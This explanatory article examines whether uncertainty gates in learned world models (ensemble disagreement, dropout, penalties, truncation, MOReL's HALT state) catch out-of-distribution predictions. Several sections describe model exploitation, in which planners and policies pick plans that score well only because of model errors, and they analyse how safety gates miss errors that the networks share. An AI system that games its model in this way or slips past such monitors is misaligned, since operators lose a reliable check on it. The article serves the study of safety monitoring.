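# Uncertainty thresholds that halt planning in learned models: whether they catch out-of-distribution predictions

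## Planning with a learned model and how its predictions go wrong

A learned model, or world model, is a neural network that takes the current situation and an action and predicts the next situation, and often a reward. Robots and other agents use such models to compare actions before taking one. When the predictions are wrong, the agent may pick a bad action because the model overrates it. One proposed safeguard is to estimate the model's uncertainty and stop planning when the estimate passes a threshold. How well this works depends on how the agent searches for plans and how the predictions fail.

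### From one prediction to a plan

The *state* describes the environment at one moment, such as the position and speed of a small wheeled robot. An *action* is a command to the motors, and the *reward* is a number that scores progress on the task. If the robot uses a camera, many world models first compress the image into a *latent state*, a short list of numbers, and make their predictions in that form.

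Feeding a predicted state back into the model with a second action gives a prediction two steps ahead. Continuing for H steps produces a *rollout*, an imagined trajectory with a horizon of H. An action sequence's score is the sum of the predicted rewards along its rollout.

A *planner* searches for a sequence of actions with a high score. There are too many sequences to try them all, so most planners of this kind sample. PlaNet, the agent Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, uses the cross-entropy method (CEM). The planner draws 1,000 random sequences of 12 actions, runs a rollout for each and keeps the 100 with the highest scores. It then shifts its sampling distribution to match those 100 and draws again. After ten rounds, the agent executes only the first action of the average sequence, takes a new observation and restarts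 the search. Replanning at every step is called model predictive control. Each decision requires 10,000 rollouts, or 120,000 individual predictions.

Newer planners follow the same procedure with different settings. *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) describes one that draws 300 candidates, keeps the best 10 and repeats this 15 times.

Hafner and colleagues also ran their search on the true simulator instead of the learned model, which gives a rough idea of how much model error lowered their scores. On a finger-spinning task, the search scored 825 with the simulator and 700 with the model. On a running task, the two scores were about equal (656 and 662). The comparison isn't clean, since the simulator version also had exact states, not just camera images. Still, planning with an imperfect model can evidently work well.

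*Towards Safe World Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), separates planning with a model from *learning from imagination*, in which imagined rollouts are used to train a policy (a function that maps a state directly to an action). The trained policy may never use the model again. An agent that plans at decision time can check the uncertainty of a prediction just before acting on it. When a policy learns from imagined rollouts, an uncertainty check can only change what the policy learns, and the model may no longer be running when the policy acts.

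### How small errors compound

Each step of a rollout takes the previous prediction as its input, including any errors. Suppose a model adds up to 1 cm of error to the wheeled robot's predicted position at each step, and the motion multiplies any existing error by 1.2 per step. The prediction is then off by at most 1 cm after one step, 1.2 × 1 + 1 = 2.2 cm after two, 3.64 cm after three, and about 40 cm after twelve, which is PlaNet's horizon.

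Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved the general form of this sum. If the one-step error is at most Δ, the error after n steps is at most

Δ × (1 + K + K² + … + Kⁿ⁻¹),

where K, the Lipschitz constant, is the largest factor by which one step can stretch the distance between two states. The bound holds with the smaller of two values of K, the model's and the real environment's. It describes a worst case, which deterministic linear systems can actually reach. For a one-step error of 1 cm it gives:

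| Stretching factor K | After 1 step | After 12 steps | After 25 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 cm | 4.7 cm | 5.0 cm |
| 1.0 | 1 cm | 12 cm | 25 cm |
| 1.2 | 1 cm | 39.6 cm | 472 cm |

Prediction errors do not always keep compounding. In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022) trained networks on a simple three-variable system whose stability they could adjust. When the system was stable, the error soon settled at a steady value. Accuracy fell quickly as the system approached instability, and once it became unstable, its states diverged too fast to plot. They concluded that the system's dynamics affect long-range error more than the choice of model does.

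Walking robots are a harder case than a stable linear system. Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, trained models of the four-legged robot ANYmal-D and measured error on a scale where always guessing the average state scores about 1.0. A model trained on 8-step rollouts had an error of 0.274 over 32 steps and 0.458 over 160. A model trained on 32-step rollouts did worse over 32 steps (0.314) but somewhat better over 160 (0.429). *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reviews the available remedies, including shorter horizons and ensembles of models, and concludes that none removes the problem.

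### Unfamiliar inputs and model exploitation

The one-step error also varies across inputs. An input is *out-of-distribution* (OOD) when it is unlike the model's training data. A neural network still returns a prediction for such an input, but the training data does not constrain how accurate that prediction is.

Planners generate OOD inputs even when the environment has not changed. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, a 2025 paper on planners that improve an action sequence by following the model's gradients, attributes this to the search, which does not keep the proposed actions close to behaviour in the training data. Unusual sequences push the model into regions of latent space that training rarely or never covered, where it makes large errors that accumulate over the rollout.

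Of the 1,000 sequences in a round, some score well because they are good and others because the model overestimates them. The planner keeps both, so the search also selects for the model's errors. *Model exploitation* occurs when the chosen plan or policy scores well in the model because of those errors.

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured this by executing the plan after every round of the search. In their Wall task, an agent must pass through a door between two rooms. The success rate peaked at 0.56 after 11 rounds of CEM and dropped to 0.39 after 30, while the predicted distance from the goal kept falling. They traced the failure to a flaw in the released training data. The agent moved two units per unit of action in the images, but only one in the stored positions. The model learned both, underestimated how far actions carry the agent, and so gave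 good scores to plans whose actions were too large.

Tian and colleagues tested thirteen combinations of model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier round had solved; in the other six, the figure was 8% or less. Replanning also corrects many failures. Under the usual protocol for Wall, which stops each search after ten rounds, success reached 0.88 by the second plan. Exploitation therefore seems to be a frequent but not inevitable hazard of long searches.

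Policies that learn from imagination can also exploit a model. When Zymla and colleagues trained a policy for ANYmal-D with no penalty on uncertainty, the policy earned more imagined reward and visited states where the model's uncertainty was higher. A stronger penalty narrowed the gap between imagined and simulated reward but also lowered the imagined reward.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

If a model's errors concentrate where it has little data, a measure of how much it lacks data could warn of them. The measure has to exclude ordinary randomness. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) give the standard definitions in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from having too little data to determine how the environment works, and it should vanish as the data grow without limit. *Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from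 randomness in the environment, and more data do not remove it.

A robot that has driven only on dry floors faces epistemic uncertainty when it reaches a wet one, because it could learn how far it slides from a few hours of driving on wet floors. A robot that tosses a fair coin faces aleatoric uncertainty, because it couldn't predict the next toss even with data from a million earlier ones. Its model may already be as good as possible, but a safeguard that reacted to any kind of uncertainty would stop the robot before every toss.

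A single network can output a variance along with its prediction. This variance captures aleatoric uncertainty but is a poor guide to epistemic uncertainty. Chua and colleagues point out that it takes arbitrary values on out-of-distribution inputs, where a warning would be most useful. The common alternative is to train several models separately and measure how much their predictions differ.

### The gate and its two errors

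A *gate* stops a process when an uncertainty score u exceeds a threshold τ. Stopping can mean ending an imagined rollout early or halting a plan in the real world. Zymla and colleagues built the first, milder kind. While their world model is training, the gate ends a rollout at the first step, from the fourth onwards, at which disagreement among five prediction heads reaches the threshold, which is 0.0808 in their main ANYmal-D setting. They state that this threshold is meant to shape training, not to certify rollouts at deployment.

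A gate can fail by letting through a bad prediction (a *miss*) or by blocking a sound one (a *false alarm*). Lowering τ reduces misses but increases false alarms, and raising it does the reverse.

Overall accuracy can hide both the miss rate and the false alarm rate. If 50 of 1,000 predictions are bad, a gate that blocks 40 of the bad ones and 95 of the sound ones has a miss rate of 20%, a false alarm rate of 10%, and an overall accuracy of 89.5%. A gate that never blocks anything has an overall accuracy of 95%, even though it misses every bad prediction.

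The miss rate matters most for a safety claim, because after a miss the agent acts on a bad prediction that the gate failed to flag. A false alarm usually wastes time or reduces reward, but it can do more harm, as when a vehicle stops in moving traffic. A gate that blocks too much also gives its operators a reason to raise the threshold or switch it off. But a low false alarm rate alone is not evidence that the gate prevents harm.

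The miss rate also depends on which predictions one counts. Wang and colleagues note that a model whose confidence is right on average may still be wrong about the plans the planner selects, which are the ones the agent carries out.

### Unfamiliar, wrong, dangerous

Counting the bad predictions that a threshold misses requires defining a bad prediction. Studies often don't distinguish between an unfamiliar input, a wrong prediction, and a dangerous outcome. For example, if a warehouse's walls are repainted, every camera image becomes unfamiliar to a robot's model, but the model may still accurately predict where the robot will roll. In that case, an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector that flags the images is correct that they are unfamiliar, but it raises a false alarm if its purpose is to catch wrong predictions.

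The ranking of out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors for image classifiers can depend on which images they are expected to accept. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) defines the ideal monitor as one that rejects exactly those inputs on which a given network is wrong. Networks that make different mistakes therefore need different monitors. Standard tests of OOD detectors instead count every image from the familiar categories as one to accept, including images that the classifier gets wrong. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) compared two detectors on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. A simple detector based on the classifier's own confidence did 27.54% worse than GradNorm under the standard rule, but 16.55% better when only correctly classified images counted as familiar.

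The opposite case, a wrong prediction on a familiar-looking input, is a more serious concern for a gate. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes errors caused by gaps in the data from errors caused by a model's structure or training. The Wall model had a problem that more of the same data would not fix. Further training on the original position labels brought its success rate to only 0.42 on 50 problems, compared with 0.84 with corrected labels.

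Tian and colleagues also tested whether unfamiliarity could identify the failed plans. They measured how close each plan's predicted end state was to the training data and scored how well this distance separated failures from successes, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The score was 0.47 on Wall and 0.46 on Cube, a task in which a robot arm moves a block. The model had predicted realistic endings for plans that did not work. The action sequences could still have been unfamiliar, but two scores based on them did only slightly better, reaching at most 0.63 on Wall and 0.56 on Cube. These results do not rule out ensemble disagreement, which is a different signal. Adding a penalty on disagreement among five models raised success on Wall from 0.39 to 0.61.

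The accuracy and uncertainty of a model's predictions don't show whether a plan is dangerous. A model may harmlessly mispredict where a scrap of paper will blow. It may also predict, confidently and correctly, that the robot's fastest route knocks over a shelf. If the reward counts only speed, the planner will choose that route, and an uncertainty threshold won't stop it because the model is confident about the outcome. Preventing the damage requires an explicit measure of it and a limit on how much a plan may cause.

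## Ensemble disagreement as a measure of what the model does not know

An uncertainty threshold can only stop predictions whose uncertainty scores exceed it. The score usually comes from an *ensemble*, a set of separately trained networks (often five) that all predict the same thing. If their predictions differ, the training data evidently did not determine the answer, but they may agree either because the data did or because the networks share a mistake.

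### From several predictions to one score

The networks in an ensemble usually have the same design, but they end up different because each starts from its own random weights and goes through the training data in its own random order. *Deep Autoregressive Density Nets vs Neural Ensembles for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl, 2024) describes the most common variant for learned models, the *bootstrap ensemble*. Each network gets its own random resample of the dataset, in which some transitions appear several times and others not at all. For a large dataset, a resample contains about 63% of the distinct transitions.

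The networks in an ensemble make similar predictions where data is plentiful, because they all have to fit much the same examples. Where there is no data, training does not push their predictions to agree, so random differences between the networks can lead to different predictions, but this is not guaranteed.

To score one step of a rollout, the planner feeds the same state and action to all N networks. Each network returns a mean μ, its best estimate of the next state, and a variance σ², its estimate of the noise around that mean. Four formulas for turning these outputs into a score recur in the literature. When the state is a single number, they are:

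- *Variance of the means*: (1/N) × Σ (μₖ − μ̄)², where μ̄ is the average of the N means.
- *Largest pairwise gap*: the maximum of |μᵢ − μⱼ| over all pairs of networks.
- *Largest predicted variance*: the maximum of σₖ² over all networks.
- *Jensen-Rényi divergence*: H(mixture) − (1/N) × Σ H(network k), where H is the entropy of a predicted distribution.

For states with many components, vector and matrix norms replace the squares and absolute values. Zymla and colleagues use the variance of the means in their truncation gate. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2021) traces the pairwise gap to MOReL and the largest predicted variance to MOPO, two 2020 methods that train policies on recorded data.

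The largest predicted variance is the highest noise estimate from any one network, so by design it measures aleatoric uncertainty and doesn't compare the networks. Lu and colleagues also tested the ensemble's total variance, which equals the variance of the networks' mean predictions plus their average predicted noise. Noise alone could therefore trigger a gate on the total variance.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) presents UNISafe, a system that overrides a robot's actions when its world model predicts a failure or becomes too uncertain. To keep noise out of the uncertainty score, UNISafe uses the Jensen-Rényi divergence. This is the entropy, or spread, of an equal mixture of the N predicted distributions, minus the average entropy of the separate distributions. The mixture's entropy reflects both noise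 and disagreement, and the average reflects noise alone, so subtracting it leaves the disagreement. If all the networks predict the same distribution, the result is zero, however noisy that distribution is.

UNISafe uses a version of entropy, H = −log ∫ p(z)² dz, that has an exact formula for mixtures of Gaussians, so the system needs no random sampling to compute it. For a single-number state and networks that all predict the same variance σ², the divergence reduces to

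−log [ (1/N²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ exp(−(μᵢ − μⱼ)² / 4σ²) ].

A gap between two networks' predictions therefore adds less to this measure when both networks predict a lot of noise, but it adds the same amount to the variance of the means however noisy the step is.

### A worked example

Suppose five networks predict a robot's next position, and the true value is 1.0 m. The table gives scores for one set of predictions that are close together and another that is spread out.

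| | Close predictions | Scattered predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Means (m) | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.2, 1.0, 1.9, 0.7, 1.2 |
| Variance of the means | 0.004 | 0.316 |
| Largest pairwise gap | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| Largest predicted variance, if every σ is 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Jensen-Rényi divergence, if every σ is 0.2 | 0.05 | 1.06 |
| Jensen-Rényi divergence, if every σ is 1.0 | 0.002 | 0.14 |

The means average 1.0 in both columns. The close predictions differ from that average by 0, 0.1, −0.1, 0 and 0. The squares of these differences add up to 0.02, and dividing by five gives 0.004. For the scattered predictions, the squares add up to 1.58, which gives 0.316.

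The divergence of the scattered set falls from 1.06 to 0.14 when the predicted noise grows, because the five distributions overlap heavily. The divergence also reaches a maximum of log 5, about 1.61, once five equally noisy predictions no longer overlap, and moving them farther apart does not increase it.

The average of the scattered predictions happens to be exactly right. If the agent acts on the average, a gate that blocks this step raises a false alarm. But if the agent's rollout uses just one of the five networks, the error could reach 0.9 m. Disagreement shows that the individual networks are unreliable, but not necessarily that their average is wrong.

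Now suppose that the floor is icy, the robot slides to 3.0 m, and the training data contains no ice. The networks again predict 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0. Their average is off by 2.0 m, but the variance is still 0.004 and the gap 0.2. None of the formulas includes the true position, so none of them can detect an error that all five networks share.

### Why networks agree on a wrong answer

*Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) counts shared errors using *average wrong agreement*, the share of pairwise comparisons in which two networks give the same wrong label.

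In one illustration, five networks label three images, and each pair of networks is compared on each image, which makes 30 comparisons. Both networks are wrong in 19 of these. Disagreement reveals the error in only 7, because in the other 12 both networks give the same wrong label.

A transition missing from the dataset is also missing from every resample, and similar networks may extrapolate across the gap in similar ways, so they can agree even where they have no data. Mislabelled data, such as the stored positions in the Wall task, also reaches every network, so they can agree on the same error. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks for engineering simulation, points out that disagreement involves no explicit comparison with the training inputs. It identifies unfamiliar inputs only if the networks respond differently to them, which only a test can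 establish.

More data won't fix an error that comes from the networks' shared design. If every network receives only the current camera frame, none can infer how fast the robot is moving, and all may predict the same average speed. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) draws on an older distinction between noise, uncertainty about a network's parameters, and the inadequacy of the model itself. The spread across an ensemble can capture at most the uncertainty about parameters.

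In many ensembles, the members share parameters as well as a design. To save computation, developers often train one large network, the *backbone*, and attach several small output *heads* that make separate predictions. Singh examined the released code of RWM-U, a world model for the ANYmal-D robot, and found that 89% of each member's parameters were identical to those of every other member. All five heads take the same internal vector as input. If the backbone has discarded a relevant detail, no head can recover it, and the missing detail is unlikely to make their predictions disagree.

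Singh also trained complete networks separately. Over 100-step rollouts on held-out data, this brought the spread closer to the size of the errors by a factor of 1.8. But the separate networks also had 3.5 times as many parameters, and a comparison at equal size was too small to confirm the gain. Zymla and colleagues try to keep their heads from becoming too similar with less computation, by training each one on its own bootstrap sample during an initial phase.

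Checking only the predicted latent state can also miss out-of-distribution predictions. Seo and colleagues describe a simulated car whose world model had no training data on driving into one of two forbidden regions. When the car should have entered that region, the model predicted that it would jump to a safe place instead. The predicted state resembled states in the training data, so a check on that state alone would find nothing wrong. Their method, UNISafe, therefore measures ensemble disagreement about the transition, using the current latent state and the action as inputs.

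Ensemble disagreement helps only if the current latent state still carries the unfamiliar detail. Lu and colleagues mention *feature collapse*, in which a network maps very different inputs to nearby internal representations. If an encoder gives an icy floor almost the same latent state as a dry one, every predictor receives a familiar input and can confidently predict dry-floor motion. The predictors in UNISafe all depend on one pretrained encoder, so adding more predictors would not remove this problem.

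### How well disagreement ranks errors

Researchers usually test the signal by computing the rank correlation between disagreement and true prediction error. A value of 1 means steps with more disagreement always have larger errors, and 0 means the two rankings are unrelated.

Lu and colleagues ran two such tests in 2021 on simulated robots, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper. They first checked each model on recordings from policies other than the one that produced its training data. They then trained policies inside the model with no uncertainty penalty, selected those whose returns the model overestimated most, and replayed in the simulator the steps those policies had taken inside the model. The replay test is closer to planning because it uses states and actions that an optimiser found by exploiting the model.

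*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) tested three model families: PreJEPA, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel. Singh tested RWM-U on ten recorded episodes of ANYmal-D.

| Study | Model and test inputs | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | HalfCheetah, recordings from other policies | 0.82 |
| Lu and colleagues | HalfCheetah, replay of exploiting policies | 0.61 |
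| Lu and colleagues | Hopper, recordings from other policies | 0.79 |
| Lu and colleagues | Hopper, replay of exploiting policies | 0.79 |
| Vakalis | PreJEPA, actions from a task policy | 0.68 |
| Vakalis | PreJEPA, random actions | 0.03 |
| Vakalis | TD-MPC2, mixed test set | 0.78 |
| Vakalis | LeWorldModel, mixed test set | 0.42 |
| Singh | RWM-U, 100-step rollouts | 0.90 |

The figures are not strictly comparable because the studies define both disagreement and error differently. But within each study, the choice of test inputs can make a large difference. The correlation between disagreement and error held up under exploitation in Hopper but fell by about a quarter in HalfCheetah. For PreJEPA, it nearly disappeared under random actions. In a follow-up, Vakalis varied the starting situation and the future actions separately, and the ranking got worse as either moved away from the training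 data.

The PreJEPA result is worrying for sampling-based planners, since a search like PlaNet's begins with random action sequences. But it comes from a single family of models, and its five predictors share a frozen image backbone, which may have made their errors more alike. Vakalis did not isolate the cause. For TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel, ensemble disagreement remained informative across their entire test sets.

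Vakalis cites a 2026 finding by Berger and colleagues that disagreement can fall during a rollout while the physical error grows. A gate that halts planning when disagreement rises would then become less likely to do so as the prediction got worse.

Singh's 0.90 may partly reflect elapsed time, since error and disagreement both tend to grow along a rollout. However, Singh found that disagreement ranked errors better than a counter of elapsed steps at every horizon from eight steps up. Disagreement also outperformed the size of the model's own predicted movement in a test on shorter segments, though one of the comparisons on full trajectories was inconclusive. All the data came from one robot with one gait on flat ground, and the released model may have been trained on those same episodes. The result therefore supports using disagreement to rank errors on familiar data, but doesn't show that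 it can detect unfamiliar data.

Lu and colleagues also used the score to detect unusually large errors. For the worst 1% of steps, the ensemble's variance reached an area under the curve of 0.93, meaning that a randomly chosen bad step scored higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one 93% of the time. Average precision, which is roughly the share of flagged steps that are bad, averaged over possible thresholds, was only 0.27. This is far better than the 0.01 or so expected from random flagging, but most alarms could still be false when bad steps are this rare.

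The choice of formula made less difference than the choice of test. On HalfCheetah recordings, the correlation was 0.82 for the total variance, 0.79 for the pairwise gap and 0.78 for the largest predicted variance. Predicted variance is meant to estimate noise, but these simulators are deterministic, and Benechehab and colleagues note that all prediction error in such an environment is epistemic. The variance a network learns there can therefore only describe its own failure to fit the data. Two more elaborate scores, which compare the networks' full probability distributions, had correlations of only 0.13 and 0.03.

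The formulas also respond differently to extra networks. Adding a sixth network to the worked example could widen the pairwise gap but not narrow it. Lu and colleagues found the total variance much more stable as they added models. They also found that the best ensemble size depended on the environment, the data and the score.

### The size of the error

The spread can rank errors well without reliably estimating their size. If it did estimate their size reliably, and the errors were Gaussian, about 68% of true values would lie within one standard deviation of the prediction. For the released RWM-U model, Singh found that 16% did after one step and 4.6% did over 100 steps.

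Part of the shortfall over 100 steps comes from the way RWM-U runs its rollouts. After each step, the code averages the five predictions and feeds the average back to every head. In the worked example, networks that had predicted positions from 0.2 to 1.9 would all start the next step from 1.0, so the next score would include only the disagreement that arises after the averaging. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, coverage over 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%, which is still only about half of what it should be.

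The shortfall also grows with rollout length. To bring coverage up to 68%, Singh had to multiply the released model's spread by 6.6 at one step and by 42 over 368 steps. The error at a given disagreement score can therefore be much larger late in a rollout than at its start.

The noise estimates in RWM-U were even worse, 1,827 times smaller than the one-step error. Singh traced this to the training objective. The code draws a random sample from the predicted Gaussian, which has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and penalises the sample's squared distance from the true value y. On average, that penalty equals (μ − y)² + σ², so the network can always lower it by shrinking σ towards zero. A gate on the largest predicted variance would be useless on such a model. The Jensen-Rényi divergence would be little better, because when σ is near zero, even tiny differences between predictions push it to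 its maximum. Singh inspected 13 public code repositories with related designs, and one of them included the same objective as an option.

### Dropout, density models and other substitutes

A full ensemble of N networks needs N times the training, storage and computation of one network. *Monte Carlo dropout* uses a single network and switches off a random subset of its internal units on every pass. Repeated passes on the same input therefore give different predictions, and their variance is the score. Zymla and colleagues use ten passes.

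In *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022) point to a theoretical flaw in dropout. Its variance need not shrink as data accumulates, so it can still indicate ignorance where none remains. They found no firm evidence on whether ensembles share this flaw. Neither method guarantees a meaningful uncertainty score on extreme inputs. The paper's experiments use agents that learn the value of actions directly, without a world model.

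The classic large comparison, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019), favours ensembles. It tested classifiers on images, text and advertising data altered by increasing amounts. Ensembles of ten networks generally did best, and dropout usually beat a plain network. Five networks gave most of the benefit on images, and doubling a single network's width did not reproduce it. Methods that varied only the last layer did worse than a plain network on altered images, which fits the weakness of heads on a shared trunk.

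Even so, every method's uncertainty estimates got worse as the data moved further from the training set. Good calibration on familiar data did not carry over to altered data. The study tested classifiers making single predictions, so its results don't apply directly to rollouts, but the PreJEPA results show the same decline with distance.

Some alternatives include how familiar an input is in the uncertainty score. *Deep kernel learning* attaches a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows away from its reference points, to a network's internal representation. *Evidential networks* output the parameters of a distribution over possible predictions in a single pass. In their theoretical summary, Charpentier and colleagues say that both methods can detect out-of-distribution inputs and that dropout and ensembles cannot. Deep kernel learning and evidential networks still depend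 on a learned representation, so feature collapse can affect them too.

A *density model* can estimate the probability of outcomes or of inputs. Benechehab and colleagues use the first kind to predict the next state. Their network predicts the state's components one at a time, each conditioned on the previous ones, so it can represent links between components that an ordinary network treats as independent. They report that a single well-calibrated model of this kind produced better policies than an ensemble on D4RL, a standard collection of recorded robot data. This is evidence that ensembles are not indispensable, but it doesn't show that the model detects unfamiliar inputs, because the model estimates only the probability of outcomes.

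The other tool estimates how common an input is in the training data, or how far it lies from the nearest examples. It can flag the icy floor even when all the networks agree, if the representation distinguishes ice from a dry floor. But distance has predicted error less well than disagreement. Vakalis measured a rank correlation with error of 0.52 for distance and 0.78 for disagreement on TD-MPC2, and 0.14 and 0.42 on LeWorldModel. Lu and colleagues found that models can predict accurately far from their training data, where a distance score would raise false alarms.

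Each of the two signals covers a weakness of the other, but combining them did not help on every model. An equal mix improved Vakalis's overall ranking on PreJEPA by 0.024, while the same mix, applied unchanged, lowered the correlation by 0.020 on TD-MPC2 and by 0.028 on LeWorldModel. Any such combination would need a fresh test on each new family of models.

The scale of the uncertainty values also varies between methods and tasks. Using the same rule for choosing a threshold, Zymla and colleagues got 0.081 for their ensemble on ANYmal-D, 0.083 for dropout at a rate of 10%, and 0.385 for dropout at a rate of 80%. Their ensemble on Ant, another simulated robot, needed 0.133. Upadhyay (2026) notes in *UNIQ* that, for ensembles that estimate the value of states, a disagreement of 0.5 may be high in one task and low in another.

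## What happens when uncertainty crosses the threshold

A high uncertainty score changes nothing by itself. The agent's designer also has to choose a response, and the options range from a deduction in an imagined rollout to stopping a machine. Roughly in order of strength, they are:

| Response | Effect | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty penalty | Imagined reward falls as uncertainty rises | Imagined rollout |
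| Truncation | The rollout ends early | Imagined rollout |
| HALT state | The rollout enters a dead end with a large penalty | Imagined rollout |
| Rejection | The planner drops the plan and looks for another | Before execution |
| Fallback policy | A different controller takes over | Real world |
| Halt | The machine stops | Real world |

A penalty doesn't strictly need a threshold, but it is the main alternative to one.

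### Penalising uncertainty

*MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) learns a model from a fixed set of recordings and trains a policy on rollouts in that model. It replaces the predicted reward r with r − λu, where u is the model's uncertainty about the step and λ sets the size of the penalty.

They justify this with a lower bound. Suppose u is never smaller than the model's true error, measured as a distance between the predicted and actual distributions of the next state, and no reward is larger than r_max. Let γ be the discount factor, which gives later rewards less weight. If λ = γ × r_max / (1 − γ), a policy's penalised return in the model cannot exceed its return in the real environment.

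This λ is very large: with γ = 0.99 and r_max = 1, it equals 99, so an error of 0.01 lowers the reward by 0.99 per step, almost the maximum reward. Yu and colleagues tune λ instead. For u, they use the largest noise estimate from any network in the ensemble, and they acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee.

The penalty still seems to help when a task requires some departure from the data. Yu and colleagues took recordings of the simulated HalfCheetah learning to run and changed the reward so that it had to jump. MOPO, which extends MBPO by adding the penalty, scored 4,017, compared with 2,971 for MBPO and 1,809 for the best recorded episode. On one Hopper dataset, however, MOPO scored 23.7 and MBPO 56.0, on a scale where an expert scores 100.

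RWM-U applies the same penalty to a walking robot. *Offline Robotic World Model* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) uses the variance of five heads' predictions as u and tests several values of λ on ANYmal-D. With λ at 0.5 or below, the policies earned high imagined rewards, but outside the model the robot collided with things or failed to walk. With λ at 2.0 or above, the robot often stood in place, presumably because standing still keeps predictions close to the training data. A value of 1.0 worked well, but the workable values all fell within a fourfold range.

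Yu and colleagues note that λ should be larger when u underestimates the true error. Singh found that RWM-U's spread underestimates the true error far more late in a rollout than at the start, so no single λ can be right for the whole rollout.

Li and colleagues also trained a policy on about an hour of recordings from a real ANYmal-D and ran it on the robot. This shows that the approach can work on hardware, but it is weaker evidence about unfamiliar conditions, because all the recordings came from an expert policy that didn't fall or collide, and the model only had to cover a narrow range of movement. The result is also hard to check independently because, as Zymla and colleagues report, the released code has no pipeline for training on recordings alone and comes with no dataset.

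### Ending the rollout early

Truncation removes every step after the uncertain one, and its effect on a plan's score depends on what replaces the missing steps. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that ending a rollout and counting zero reward from then on is equivalent to sending the agent to a state it can never leave, where the reward is always zero.

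Counting zero reward after a plan is cut off makes truncation unattractive when rewards are positive, but can make it attractive when they are negative. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches its charger, and a familiar route takes ten steps, for a score of −10. A plan that starts with an unfamiliar step ends there with a score of −1, so the planner would prefer it. A designer can avoid this by adding an estimate of the reward still to come after the last accepted state. Truncation then discards doubtful predictions without necessarily lowering the plan's score.

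Some planners truncate rollouts while the agent is acting. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, 2026) uses a planner to improve a trained policy's actions. The planner shifts each predicted state towards a worse one nearby, so that the chosen action will also work in worse conditions than expected. These shifts can push the model into unfamiliar regions, so the planner ends a rollout when the largest gap between two networks' predictions passes a threshold. The agent still acts at every step, however many rollouts are cut short. On Reacher, a simulated robot arm, the planner improved robustness only with truncation; without it, the planner did worse than the original policy.

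Checking each step separately can miss uncertainty that builds up slowly. Infoprop, a method from *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2025), limits both the uncertainty of a single step and the total along the rollout.

Many methods advance a rollout by picking one network at random and sampling from its predicted distribution. The sample then combines two kinds of randomness, the environment's noise and the differences between networks. Infoprop treats the sample as a noisy measurement of what the real environment would have done. For a state with one component, let σ² be the estimated noise of the environment and d² the variance of the networks' means. Once the sample is known, the remaining variance in the environment's next state is

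σ²d² / (σ² + d²).

If the networks agree exactly, d² is zero and so is the remaining variance. Infoprop converts the remaining uncertainty into an entropy, treats that entropy as the information lost in that step, and adds up the losses along the rollout. Suppose the limits are 1 bit for a single step and 3 bits in total. A rollout that loses 0.4 bits per step stays under the single-step limit, but it ends at the eighth step, when the total reaches 3.2 bits.

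The method assumes that, wherever it trusts the model, the networks do not underestimate the environment's noise and their average prediction has no systematic error. In a simple test system, Frauenknecht and colleagues found that Infoprop rollouts stayed close to real trajectories and were only slightly more random.

Both assumptions can fail without raising the score. For example, an error that all the networks share leaves d² close to zero. The remaining variance also can never exceed the noise estimate σ², so if a model's noise estimates have collapsed, as Singh found in RWM-U, Infoprop would register almost no information loss however much the networks disagreed.

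### MOReL and the HALT state

MOReL combines truncation with a penalty. Like MOPO, it trains a policy on a fixed set of recordings. Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) prove a theorem about an ideal version, then describe a practical one.

The *unknown state-action detector* labels a combination of state and action as known only if the model's predicted distribution of next states is guaranteed to be within a total variation distance α of the true one. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. With α = 0.01, for example, the model's probability that the robot falls after a known combination is within one percentage point of the true probability. The detector labels all other combinations unknown, even where the model happens to be accurate, so the ideal detector can raise false alarms but never misses an error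 larger than α.

The next step is to build a *pessimistic MDP*. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical description of a decision problem in terms of states, actions, transitions and rewards. The pessimistic one copies the learned model and adds a state called HALT:

- Any unknown combination of state and action leads to HALT with certainty.
- Every action in HALT leads back to HALT and pays −κ, a large penalty.
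- Known combinations keep the model's predicted transitions and their ordinary rewards.

Any planning or learning algorithm can then search for the best policy in this altered problem. HALT exists only in the model, so reaching it does not stop a real machine.

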